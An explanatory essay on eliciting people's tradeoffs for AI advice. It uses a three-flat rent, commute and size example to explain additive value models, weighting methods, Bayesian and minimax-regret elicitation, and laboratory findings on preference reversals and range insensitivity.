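# Structured value elicitation for AI advice: do explicit tradeoffs work better than conversation?

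## What it means for advice to respect a person's tradeoffs

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants from a decision, so that someone else can advise on it or make it for them. Financial advisers do it when they ask clients how much risk they are willing to take. Doctors do it before treatments that only some patients would want. Chat assistants built on large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do it whenever somebody asks them which laptop or pension to choose.

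An adviser can learn a person's priorities in two broad ways. In free-form dialogue, the person talks and the adviser interprets. In structured elicitation, the adviser asks the person to rate options, weigh factors or choose between two alternatives, then feeds the answers into an explicit model of the person's preferences. Decision analysts have worked on structured methods for decades, while chat assistants mostly rely on free-form dialogue. Whether borrowing these methods would help assistants respect people's priorities better is partly an empirical question. It also depends on what respecting someone's priorities means, which is easiest to see in a small decision.

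### Three flats

Someone has to choose one of these:

| Flat | Rent per month | Commute | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,400 | 45 min | 400 sq ft |
| B | $1,900 | 25 min | 550 sq ft |
| C | $2,300 | 15 min | 700 sq ft |

The attributes of a decision are the features of the options that matter to the choice, which here are rent, commute and size. No flat is best on all three, so facts about the flats alone cannot determine which one to choose. Moving from A to C cuts the commute by 30 minutes and adds 300 square feet for an extra $900 a month, and whether that is worthwhile depends on the person paying the rent.

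The additive value model turns that judgement into arithmetic. Each attribute gets a score from 0 (the worst of the three flats) to 1 (the best). B's commute is 20 minutes shorter than A's, out of a possible 30, so it scores 0.67; its rent scores 0.44 and its size 0.5. A scores 1 on rent and 0 on everything else, and C the reverse. Each attribute also gets a weight, a number for how much moving from the worst level to the best on that attribute counts against the same move on the others. The weights add up to 1, and a flat's total is

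total = (rent weight × rent score) + (commute weight × commute score) + (size weight × size score).

Here are three people who would all say that rent matters most to them:

| Weights (rent, commute, size) | A | B | C | Price of one minute | Price of one sq ft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.50 | **0.52** | 0.50 | $18.00 | $1.20 |
| 0.6, 0.25, 0.15 | **0.60** | 0.51 | 0.40 | $12.50 | $0.75 |
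| 0.4, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.54 | **0.60** | $26.25 | $1.88 |

They should live in three different flats. "Rent matters most" is a ranking, and a ranking does not fix the tradeoff.

The prices in the last two columns are calculated from the weights. In the first row, the commute weight of 0.3 spread over 30 minutes is 0.01 per minute, and the rent weight of 0.5 spread over $900 makes 0.01 worth $18. So this person would pay $18 a month in rent to shorten the commute by one minute. Moving from A to B saves them 20 minutes (worth $360) and adds 150 square feet (worth $180) but costs $500 more, so B is worth $40 a month more to them overall.

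A weight only has meaning relative to the range between the best and worst options on its criterion. Suppose a fourth flat comes up at $3,200, doubling the rent range to $1,800. If the person keeps the same weights, 0.5 for rent and 0.3 for commute, those weights now imply that a minute of commuting is worth $36 in rent, twice as much as before, even though the person's preferences haven't changed. The British government's guidance *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* treats this range as the critical element of the method, and decision analysts have several procedures for getting people to keep it in mind.

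### Two assistants

Suppose the first person in the table consults two assistants. One asks in conversation what they are looking for, learns that money is tight but the commute is wearing them down, and recommends B with a sensible paragraph about balance. The other asks how much extra rent they would pay to cut the commute from 45 minutes to 15, asks the same about space, calculates that B comes out $40 a month ahead, and recommends it.

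The advice is identical, but the person can do more with the second version. They can decide that $18 a minute is too much, or correct a number the assistant got wrong. They can also see that B's lead is small, and that if the landlord adds $50 to B's rent, B drops behind both of the others. Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues (2026), in *GUIDE*, make this argument for their system, in which a language model asks the questions but a separate statistical model holds the estimated weights. Developers can inspect and edit that model, whereas in an ordinary assistant the same choices are mixed together in a prompt or in the network itself.

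Explicit tradeoffs also show which questions are worth asking. With a square foot valued at $1.20, A is best if a minute is worth less than $16, B is best between $16 and $22, and C is best above that. An adviser who knows that the person values a minute at between $5 and $10 can recommend A without asking further, but needs to ask if the range is $10 to $20. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle in a set of test problems that includes apartment choice. A model should act if one option is best under every preference still possible, and ask only if no option is. Models were poor at leaving unnecessary questions unasked. Of the 321 decisions that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got wrong or returned in unreadable form, 303 were on tasks where it already had the information it needed to act.

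One argument for conversation is that the formula includes only the three attributes somebody entered. For example, the person's sister may live near A and look after the baby on Tuesdays. Few people would put that on a form, but it might matter more than everything they did enter.

Conditional preferences are also hard to capture. In "I don't mind a long commute if I can get a seat", how much one attribute matters depends on another, and a model that adds attributes up separately can't represent that unless someone builds it in. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge this limit in the design of GUIDE, which has a second layer of rules for categorical and conditional preferences that weights cannot express.

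Reasons are also part of the case, and I think they would be its most underrated part if this were a matter of taste rather than arithmetic.

 

Someone who wants a short commute because the nursery shuts at six may get the full benefit from a cut to 25 minutes and no more from a further cut to 15. B's commute then scores 1 instead of 0.67, and the third person in the table, whose weights favored C, should take B (0.65 against 0.60). Asking only for weights would never have revealed this. People also change their minds as they talk, and a conversation can adjust when they do.

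### Where advice goes wrong

Both cases are easier to understand once we separate the ways advice can fail. The person may not know or say what they want, the adviser may misread what they say, or the adviser may understand them and still recommend something else.

In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked participants in three studies to list their objectives for decisions that mattered to them. The participants omitted nearly half of the objectives they later identified as relevant, and they rated the missing ones almost as important as those they had listed. An adviser who works only from a person's opening request therefore starts out knowing only about half of that person's relevant objectives.

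Sometimes people don't yet have a preference for advice to respect, and they form one while answering the question. Psychologists call these constructed preferences. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) had 25 people imagine shopping for a sweater and asked them about ten of its features. For each feature, participants could answer right away or first ask for examples or a technical explanation. Every participant asked for help at least once. They stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. The researchers counted any non-empty answer as a preference, so the study is better evidence that plain questions are not enough than that the help produced preferences worth acting on.

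Misreading is harder to catch, because it takes some independent record of what the person meant. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, avoided the need for one by looking for contradictions. For example, a tester could give a model one person's description of what they want and ask for the most that person would pay for flat A and for flat B. The tester would separately ask how much B's rent would have to change before the person was indifferent between the two at their listed rents. For the person who values a minute at $18, the first two answers should differ by $540, and the third should be a $40 rise. Across six models and examples with flights, apartments and hotels, the mismatches were large and persistent. If the person's preferences fit a dollar scale at all, at least one of the mismatched answers must be wrong about them.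 Passing the test would be weaker evidence, since a model can be consistently wrong.

The clearest evidence that models can understand a person's priorities without fully applying them comes from housing. In *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum*, Lo (2026) gave models invented renters, each with 120 real New York listings, and asked for five recommendations. Changing one sentence to put rent first instead of commute lowered the median recommended rent by $646 a month, which shows that the models understood the change. Yet the recommendations still cost $606 a month more than the five cheapest flats that met the renter's requirements. The gap was still $611 when Lo told the models to minimise rent and use commute only to break ties within $50, so a renter's remaining interest in a shorter commute is unlikely to explain it.

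*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) reports a similar result in medicine, on thinner evidence. Four models acknowledged the patient's stated values in every trial that included any, but their ratings of how aggressive their recommended treatment was moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale. The study used two patient cases, and nobody knows how far the ratings should have moved. The direction of the changes is more informative. When the patient's words implied a clear direction, the ratings from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, moved that way only 62.5% of the time.

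A single overall score doesn't show which of these failures occurred. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on tailoring explanations to simulated users, which are programs that stand in for people and have hidden preferences. In 29.0% of cases, the tailored answer fitted the user worse than a generic one. The models had up to five turns to ask questions but asked 1.42 on average, which suggests they were missing information. However, a bad final answer could equally come from misjudging a reply or ignoring it.

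Structure affects all three problems, including unstated wants, which might seem to call for conversation. Computing the totals removes the slip between understanding and recommending, at least for whatever is in the model. Structure can also help people discover what they want. *Improving the generation of decision objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) found that people listed more objectives, of no lower quality, when they had category names to work from, or when someone challenged them to do better and warned them that important ones were missing. But a form can also cause misreading, if the person takes "weight" to mean importance in general and the software uses it for the swing from worst to best.

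### Three measures of success

To judge which method better respects a person's tradeoffs, a researcher has to decide what counts as that person's true tradeoffs. The common measures are based on different definitions.

Regret is the score of the person's best option minus the score of the recommended one. (Medical researchers also measure decision regret, a patient's later feeling about the choice, which is a different thing.) If *u* is the person's true scoring function, *x\** their best option and *x* the recommendation, then

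regret = *u*(*x\**) − *u*(*x*).

For the third person in the table, whose best flat is C, a recommendation of A has a regret of 0.20, equivalent to $450 a month, and a recommendation of B has a regret of 0.06, or about $144. Regret thus distinguishes near misses from bad recommendations. Calculating it requires knowing *u*, which is easy with simulated users because the researcher wrote it. Tiwari and colleagues scored GUIDE this way on five invented investors, each with a hidden function that adds up weighted features. GUIDE also assumes that preferences take this form, so the test provides little evidence of how well it would work for people whose preferences do not.

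Values congruence is agreement between the option a person chose and what they said mattered. It is the main outcome in *Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021), a review of trials of methods that help patients sort out their priorities. The measure treats patients' own statements as the truth, which makes it usable with real people, but it misses anything they failed to mention. It also favours methods that calculate and show which option best fits the stated values. A patient who simply follows the option shown will count as congruent, even if the stated values left out what they cared about most.

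The match rate is the share of a person's own choices that an adviser predicts correctly. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people choose between pairs of lotteries, write instructions for an AI agent, and then choose between new pairs. Agents given the earlier choices predicted 74% of the new ones, and agents given the written instructions predicted 71%. This measure counts whatever a person picks as correct, including mistakes, so an adviser that steered someone away from a mistake would score lower. People's picks can also change with how a question is framed.

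These measures can give different results for the same advice. Suppose the person gives weights of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, the assistant recommends A, and the person views the flats and signs for C. The recommendation fits their stated weights but not their choice. Its regret is zero if the stated weights are the true ones, and $450 a month if the true weights are those in the table's last row. The person may have signed for C because the letting agent rushed them, or because seeing its living room made them realize that space mattered more to them than they had thought.

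## How tradeoffs are turned into numbers

Adding up weighted scores accurately represents only some people's preferences. The decision analysts Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the conditions in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, a 1976 book that became a standard text. Their chapter *Tradeoffs Under Certainty*, in the later edition (Keeney and Raiffa, 1993), reduces the problem to how much of one objective a person would give up for a fixed gain on another. A weighted sum works if that amount does not depend on the remaining attributes.

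### When a weighted sum fits

Suppose a renter works from home whenever the flat has room for a desk. In a 400-square-foot flat, they would pay $500 a month more to cut the commute from 45 minutes to 15. In a 700-square-foot flat they wouldn't, because they would rarely commute. An additive model can't represent these preferences, whatever weights it uses. When two flats are the same size, size adds the same number of points to both, so only rent and commute affect which scores higher, and the result is the same at 400 square feet as at 700.

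This renter violates preferential independence, which requires that preferences over any group of attributes not depend on the levels at which the others are fixed. Smith and Dyer (2021) explain in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* that, with three or more attributes, an additive value model exists if and only if this condition holds. An adviser can sometimes correct a violation by redefining an attribute. For example, hours of travel per month already accounts for the days spent at home.

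A weighted sum fits some preferences much worse. *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis* (Abbas, 2010) values a peanut butter and jelly sandwich with a formula that multiplies the thicknesses of its ingredients, so a sandwich with no bread is worth nothing, whereas a weighted sum would still give it some value for the filling.

Even when some weighted sum fits a person's preferences, advisers can arrive at the wrong one by having the person rate each attribute on its own, as they usually do. Smith and Dyer imagine a patient who values a life at its health level times the square root of its length in years, with spending held constant. Taking logarithms turns that product into a sum, so preferential independence holds. But if asked which health level lies halfway between 0.2 and 1, this patient would naturally say 0.6, whereas the additive formula needs 0.45.

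An adviser who adds up the natural ratings can badly misrank lives. Suppose health runs from 0.2 to 1, length runs from 0 to 50 years, and the two get equal weights. Two years in perfect health then score 0.60 and eighteen years at half health score 0.49, although the eighteen years are worth 50% more by the patient's own formula.

Attributes can safely be rated separately only if an improvement on one is worth the same whatever the levels of the others. Decision analysts call this condition difference independence. It fails for health and length of life, because better health is worth more in a longer life. Smith, a professor of decision science, admits overlooking the role of this assumption until an argument about a US Air Force model with 134 attributes, whose builders said only that they had used standard techniques.

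When outcomes are uncertain, a weighted sum requires a stricter condition called additive independence, which means that preferences depend only on the odds for each attribute taken separately. Suppose a renter can choose between two lotteries, each decided by a coin toss. The first gives either a cheap flat near work or an expensive flat far away. The second gives either a cheap flat far away or an expensive one near work. Both offer an even chance of low rent and an even chance of a short commute, so a weighted sum has to rate them equally. A cautious renter would violate additive independence by preferring the second lottery, which can't result in both a high rent and a long commute.

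Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, gives a theorem that accommodates the cautious renter. It covers people who satisfy preferential independence and whose attitude to gambles on one attribute does not depend on the levels of the others. Their utility is either a weighted sum or a formula that also multiplies attributes together. To find out which, the adviser measures the utility of having one attribute at its best and everything else at its worst, and repeats this for each attribute. If the results add up to 1, the sum is correct. If the cautious renter gives 0.6 for rent and 0.6 for commute, the formula is

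utility = 0.6 × rent score + 0.6 × commute score − 0.2 × rent score × commute score.

The lottery that guarantees one good attribute is then worth 0.6, and the all-or-nothing lottery 0.5.

Keeney tried this with the nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and who had to weigh shortages against blood expiring unused. The nurse had no scientific training, yet Keeney felt the questioning went very smoothly. However, the case involved only one enthusiastic person and two attributes. Winterfeldt and Fischer (1973), in *Multi-Attribute Utility Theory*, considered it impossible to test the conditions rigorously in complex real decisions, because people would have to rank complicated options consistently, and they want help because they can't. They still supported using additive models because these approximate other models rather well, provided that more of each attribute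 is always better or always worse.

### Six ways to ask

The renter in the earlier example values a commuting minute at $18 and a square foot at $1.20, so the weights are 0.5 for rent, 0.3 for commute and 0.2 for size. An adviser who doesn't know these numbers could find them in several ways.

Direct rating is the quickest method. The adviser asks how important each attribute is from 0 to 100, then divides each answer by the total. Answers of 100, 60 and 40 give the right weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. But the adviser has to assume that the renter was rating how much the difference between the worst and best flats on the list matters for each attribute, even though the adviser never mentioned that difference.

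Swing weighting includes that difference in the question. The renter imagines a flat with the worst level of everything: $2,300, 45 minutes and 400 square feet. They choose the one attribute they would most like to move to its best level, and that swing gets 100 points. In this case, it is cutting the rent to $1,400. They then rate the other swings against it, giving 60 points to cutting the commute to 15 minutes and 40 to an extra 300 square feet. This still assumes that people can judge the size of an improvement in the abstract. The economist Mark Machina, whom Smith and Dyer quote, would ask what such a question meant.

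Indifference tradeoffs replace the abstract judgement with a choice. The renter starts with a flat at $1,400 with a 45-minute commute and names the rent at which a 15-minute commute would be equally attractive. This renter would say $1,940. The same question about size gives $1,760. The shorter commute is worth $540 and the extra space $360, against a rent range of $900, so the ratio of rent to commute to size is 900 : 540 : 360, which gives the same weights as before. This calculation assumes that a minute is worth the same at every level of rent. Smith and Dyer point out that this kind of assumption can fail, since a doctor choosing between job offers might pay more to live in San Francisco on a higher salary.

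The mathematician Thomas Saaty developed the analytic hierarchy process in the 1970s. In this method, the renter compares attributes two at a time on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important), and software computes the weights that best fit the answers. Three attributes take three comparisons, one more than the weights require, so the software can also detect contradictions. One weakness is that the scale is coarse, so rounding can change the recommendation. This renter's true ratios are 1.67 for rent against commute, 2.5 for rent against size and 1.5 for commute against size. If they round these to 2, 3 and 2, the weights are 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16, and the recommendation changes from B to A. If they round 2.5 down to 2 instead, B stays ahead. Like direct rating, the usual comparison question also leaves out the attributes' ranges.

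Market researchers mostly use conjoint analysis, which doesn't ask about "importance". The renter chooses between whole flats, and a statistical model finds the weights that best reproduce the choices. Someone who prefers a $1,900 flat with a 15-minute commute to a $1,400 flat of the same size with a 45-minute commute values each minute saved at $16.67 or more. If they turn down the shorter commute at $2,000, they value each minute at $20 or less. Choosing is more natural than weighing, but it takes many choices to cover many attributes, and researchers often fill the gaps with other people's answers. The model also treats a choice as evidence about tradeoffs even when the person looked only at the rent.

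The standard gamble measures utility for decisions under risk. The renter compares getting flat A for certain with a gamble that gives the best level of everything with probability *p* and the worst level of everything otherwise. The *p* that makes them indifferent is A's utility. Abbas lists the existence of such a number among five rules that together imply choosing by expected utility. Since A has the best rent and the worst of everything else, its *p* is also the figure for rent that Keeney's theorem requires. However, *p* reflects the renter's caution as well as their tradeoffs, so someone who hates gambling will demand a high *p* regardless of how they value rent against the other features.

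An adviser can ask any of these questions in conversation. In *Energy Policy and Value Tradeoffs*, Keeney (1975) built a utility function with eleven attributes, including deaths, radioactive waste and electricity generated, and printed the dialogue with comments on why various questions were asked. The procedure counts as structured because the answers go into a formula.

### Why a weight needs its range

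As the earlier example showed, adding a $3,200 flat to the list doubles the price that the same weights put on a minute, from $18 to $36. The general formula is

price of a minute = (commute weight ÷ rent weight) × (rent range ÷ commute range).

If the rent range doubles, the rent weight must double relative to the others to keep the price at $18. The weights become 1, 0.3 and 0.2, or about 0.67, 0.20 and 0.13 after dividing by their sum.

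Keeping the old weights after a range changes can change the advice. If the new flat's commute and size fall within the existing ranges, the old weights give C a score of 0.75, B 0.66 and A 0.50, so adding a flat the renter would never take moves the recommendation from B to C. With the corrected weights, B leads by $40 a month, as it did before. In experiments, people tend to adjust their weights too little when a range changes. An assistant could avoid the problem by storing "$18 a minute" instead of "0.3", since the price doesn't depend on which flats are listed.

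### Learning weights from a few choices

The procedures described so far produce a single set of weights, as if the answers contained no error. Bayesian elicitation instead assigns a probability to each of many possible sets and updates those probabilities after every answer.

Suppose the adviser thinks two sets equally likely. The thrifty weights are 0.6 for rent, 0.25 for commute and 0.15 for size, and the comfort weights are 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. The renter chooses A over B. To learn from this, the adviser needs a model of how people choose, and a common one is the Bradley-Terry model:

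probability of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(A's score − B's score) ÷ temperature)).

The temperature says how noisy the choices are. Near zero, people always pick the option with the higher score, and at high temperatures they might as well toss a coin. With a temperature of 0.1, the update goes like this:

| | A's score | B's score | Probability of choosing A | Belief before | Belief after |
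|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thrifty weights | 0.600 | 0.508 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Comfort weights | 0.400 | 0.536 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.22 |

The last column is each set's prior belief times its probability of producing the answer, divided by the sum of these products for both sets. For one set, this is 0.357 ÷ (0.357 + 0.102) = 0.78.

How much an answer shifts the belief depends heavily on the temperature. At 0.5, the default Tiwari and colleagues use in GUIDE, the same answer would raise the belief in the thrifty weights only to 0.56.

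The same method can also choose which question to ask. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) defines a question's expected information gain as the drop in uncertainty about the weights, averaged over the possible answers. With two equally likely sets of weights, the adviser starts with one bit of uncertainty. Asking about A and B removes 0.20 bits on average, and asking about B and C removes 0.12. Asking about A and C removes 0.47, because the two sets differ most on that pair, so the adviser should have asked about it first.

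Real systems can't list every possible set of weights, so they track a sample. GUIDE keeps 200 weighted guesses. It measures uncertainty about the ranking of the options, while Handa and colleagues measure uncertainty about the weights themselves. The difference matters when several sets of weights produce the same ranking, because a question that distinguishes between them improves the adviser's estimate of the renter's weights without changing the ranking.

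All this requires starting probabilities, and a bad guess about them can distort the first few recommendations. Minimax regret does without them. The adviser keeps every set of weights that is consistent with the answers so far, and recommends the option whose worst-case regret is smallest. Before any questions, the regrets are:

| | If the thrifty weights are right | If the comfort weights are right | Worst case |
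|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.06 | **0.09** |
| C | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

B is the safest recommendation, even though it is not the best option under any of the possible preferences. The adviser then asks the question expected to reduce the worst-case regret most. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* has a model act once one option is best under every preference still possible, which amounts to waiting until the worst-case regret reaches zero.

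The basic version's weakness is that it treats every answer as certain. Choosing A over B contradicts the comfort weights, so the adviser discards them and recommends A. If the renter chose A by mistake, the adviser can't recover the correct weights, and its recommendation costs this renter $450 a month. The Bayesian adviser would also recommend A at this point, but it still gives the comfort weights a 22% chance of being correct, which later answers can raise.

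### How exact the weights have to be

All this effort might be unnecessary if rough weights worked just as well. The best-known evidence that they do comes from the psychologist Robyn Dawes. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), compared expert judgement with several ways of weighting the same information. The figures are correlations with what actually happened:

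| Prediction | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judges from Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades, judges from Oregon | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The random weights were constrained only in sign, so that better test scores always counted in a student's favour. Even these beat the judges, and in three rows equal weights beat the weights fitted by regression. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing what information to look at and bad at combining it. In one study he cites, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity. Their ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression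 on the features they had coded did.

This supports using a formula to do the adding, but it doesn't show that an adviser can skip the weights. Dawes's formulas predicted an outcome that someone could check later, while a renter's tradeoffs depend on what the renter wants.

Crude weights also need a condition that flats on a shortlist rarely meet. Dawes notes that different weightings agree closely as long as the attributes, once on a common scale, are not negatively correlated. Take one formula that counts attribute Y double and another that counts attribute X double. If X and Y have a correlation of *r*, the two totals have a correlation of

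(4 + 5*r*) ÷ (5 + 4*r*).

The two formulas' scores have a correlation of 0.80 when the attributes are uncorrelated and 0.93 when the correlation between attributes, *r*, is 0.5, so the choice of formula hardly matters. When *r* is −0.8, the two formulas' scores are uncorrelated.

The attributes of shortlisted options are often negatively correlated. Once the renter has crossed out every flat that is worse than another in all respects, the remaining cheap ones tend to be far away or small. For flats A, B and C, the rent and commute scores have a correlation of −0.99. Equal weights would rank C first for every renter, including the thrifty one, for whom A is $300 a month better.

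Dawes's own showcase example has the same limit. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new bullet, opponents objected to the injuries it would cause, and the two sides could not agree on weights. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman suggested weighting stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders equally. They found a bullet that was better than the existing one on all three, and the city adopted it. According to a footnote, all but eight of the bullets were inferior to some other bullet, and any weighting rule would have picked one of those eight. Rough weights were enough to rule out the bad bullets, but which of the eight was best still depended on how much injury the city would accept for more stopping power.

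### When to ask and when to guess

Questions take time, and an assistant can often guess the answer from what other people want. Park, Donahue and Raghavan, in *When to Ask a Question* (2026), model that choice. Each user has *n* yes-or-no preferences and belongs to one of two groups with opposite tastes, except that each preference flips with probability *p*. The assistant asks about *k* of them and guesses the rest. If it guesses *B* of them wrong, the user's score is

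*n* − *k* − *B*,

so a question costs as much as a mistake.

Suppose there are ten preferences and the groups are equally large. Without asking, the assistant gets half of the preferences wrong, for a score of 5. If preferences flip 10% of the time, asking one question raises the expected score to 7.4, because the assistant can infer the user's probable group from the answer, and from that most of the other preferences. If they flip 40% of the time, the assistant learns little from the answer, and asking lowers the expected score to 4.7.

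Unequal group sizes change the result, to the disadvantage of users in the smaller group. Suppose 90% of users belong to the larger group, there are six preferences, and everyone shares their group's preferences. If the assistant assumes that everyone belongs to the larger group, the average score is 5.4, because the majority score 6 and the minority, for whom every guess is wrong, score 0. Asking one question would identify everyone's group and give every user a score of 5. An assistant that maximises the average therefore never asks.

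Park and colleagues also tried the approach on real tastes, using 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. They counted each person's top two as liked and treated each question asked as equal to 0.3 of a mistake. Asking four questions gave the best average score. With a strong enough penalty for leaving some users far behind others, the best number rose to nine, and with a stronger penalty it rose to all ten. This is partly because each question counted for so little that asking all ten still left each person with a score of 7. In the two-group model, where a question counts as a full mistake, asking everything leaves everyone with zero, and as the penalty grows the best number of questions first rises and then falls. Both versions assume that a question burdens every user equally, so neither covers the person with unusual tastes who also has the least patience for questions.

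## Laboratory evidence that preferences shift with the question

Since the late 1960s, psychologists have asked the same people about the same decision in different ways, and the answers often contradict each other. Someone who values a commuting minute at $18 should give answers consistent with that figure whether an adviser asks for ratings, prices or choices between flats. Critics conclude from the contradictions that structured questions partly create the preferences that advisers use them to measure.

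### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The best-known contradiction involves two bets. The safe bet gives a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gives a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs are almost the same, at $3.95 and $3.94. Someone who would rather play the safe bet should also want a higher price to sell it than to sell the long shot. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) predicted in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* that many people would choose the safe bet and still put a higher price on the long shot.

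They ran three experiments in which students first chose between bets in pairs and later priced each bet on its own. In the first, 173 men named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. They chose the safe bet about half the time, and 127 of them went on to price the long shot higher in every pair where they had done so. The opposite reversal was rare:

| Participants | Price requested | Stakes | Chose the safe bet: share pricing the long shot higher | Chose the long shot: share pricing the safe bet higher |
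|---|---|---|---|---|
| 173 | Selling | Imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| 66 | Buying | Imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| 14 | Selling | Real | 56% | 11% |

Indifference doesn't explain the result, because students who then reversed had preferred the safe bet about as strongly as students who stayed consistent. The two groups averaged 3.10 and 3.06, respectively, on a four-point scale of preference strength.

The third experiment had only 14 students, but it was designed to help them answer consistently. Each student saw every pair of bets three times, was reminded of their first two answers before the last round, and played the bets on a roulette wheel for money. To encourage honest prices, the experimenter spun the wheel to generate a random offer for each bet. If the offer was at least the student's price, the student sold the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise, the student played it. Overstating a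 price couldn't raise the sale price, and it risked missing a good offer. Six students still reversed in every pair where they chose the safe bet, and five more did so in some of those pairs.

Lichtenstein and Slovic kept a transcript of an interview with a participant who had chosen the safe bet all three times. His final prices were 400 points for that bet and 550 for the long shot. A trader could sell him the long shot for 550, let him swap it for the safe bet he prefers, buy that back for 400, and start again, making 150 points each time.

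The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tested for preference reversals in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), and the effect persisted despite their changes to the method (Collins and James, 2015). They reported more reversals when money was at stake, although later modelling has cast doubt on the usual way of measuring this. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, experienced gamblers at a Las Vegas casino also reversed their preferences, even on bets that lose money on average.

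### Why the two answers differ

One explanation, called compatibility, is that people give more weight to information in the same units as the answer. A price is in dollars, so people start from the dollars they could win and adjust down for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. In the first experiment, selling prices for long shots averaged $3.56 above their expected value, while prices for safe bets averaged 7 cents below.

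The second experiment used 49 pairs of bets, enough to see which features of the bets affected choices and which affected prices. More people priced the long shot above the safe bet when its prize was larger relative to the safe bet's (a correlation of 0.55), but the relative size of the prize had no relation to which bet they chose (−0.03). Possible losses affected choices but not prices. People chose the safe bet 73% of the time when the long shot carried the larger loss, and 34% of the time when the safe bet carried it. One student had priced a bet at just under half its prize, though it had only a 7 in 36 chance of winning. He explained that when choosing he had looked at the odds, but "as for bidding, I was looking at the relative point value."

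A second explanation, prominence, is that the attribute a person considers most important counts for more in a choice than in a rating. Mellers, Weber and colleagues build this into their theory of preference reversals in *Utility invariance despite labile preferences* (1995). A renter might give equal ratings to a cheap, distant flat and an expensive, close one, then choose the cheap one because rent is the easiest reason to act on. An adviser who learns from choices would then infer that the renter would pay less to save a minute of travel than an adviser who learns from ratings would. Similarly, Fischer found in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) that tradeoff questions put more weight on the most important attribute than direct ratings or swing weights did.

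Results like these led psychologists to the idea of constructed preference. On this view, people asked to price a long shot work out a figure from whatever the question brings to mind. Another student told Lichtenstein and Slovic that the long shot's worth to him "changed because it wasn't being compared with something."

Mellers and colleagues offer a more moderate reading, in which the value people see in each outcome stays the same and only the weights or the strategy change from task to task. The renter would always feel the same way about a 15-minute commute, but how much that feeling counts against rent would depend on the question. This is only limited help to an adviser, who needs to know the weights.

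### Weights that ignore the range

The weight a person gives to rent should change with the range of rents among the apartments being compared. *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives* (Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt, 1978) tested whether people make this adjustment. Students weighted six attributes of five apartments, and did the same for five possible sites for a gas plant. The researchers then widened or narrowed the range of one attribute, such as break-ins per year, and asked for new weights. They instructed the students to take ranges into account. Only one of the 40 revised weights was correct, though 19 moved in the right direction, while 16 moved in the wrong direction and five did not change.

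The researchers suspected that the task was too complicated, so they tried one with three cars and two attributes. They told students that mileage counted twice as much as the car's weight, and then that somebody had found a way to double every car's mileage. The right answer was that mileage should now count four times as much as weight. Of the 34 students who were free to leave the numbers unchanged, 24 said that nothing should change, and five gave the right answer. Another group read instructions implying that a change was necessary, and two-thirds of those who gave usable revisions changed the numbers in the wrong direction.

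Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt blame the word "importance". People can say how important rent is without seeing any flats, presumably because they have a normal range of rents in mind. They see no reason to change that opinion when an unusual flat appears on the list.

More careful questions reduce the problem. Monat's *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (2009) collects results on an index where 0 means people don't adjust their weights and 1 means they adjust them fully. In Fischer's experiments, direct ratings scored 0.12, swing weights 0.62, and tradeoff questions between 0.63 and 0.78. Von Nitzsch and Weber's *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993) also found too little adjustment with both methods tested, with a mean of 0.34. Inferring the weights statistically worked better than asking for ratios directly.

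Suppose we add the $3,200 flat from the earlier example to the renter's list. If the rent weight rises by only 12% of the required amount, the new weights imply that a minute is worth $32. If it rises by 62% of that amount, they imply $22, much closer to the true $18.

Monat shows how serious this problem can be, using three cars priced at $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The buyer puts a weight of 0.7 on price and 0.1 each on mileage, performance and style. The most expensive car is best on everything except price, and the cheapest is worst or joint worst on everything else. But the software stretches the $200 price range over the whole scale, so the cheapest car scores 7 out of 10 and the most expensive scores 3. With fully adjusted weights, the most expensive car wins by 8.2 to 1.8. With the partial adjustment typical of swing weighting, the cheapest still wins by 5.1 to 4.9.

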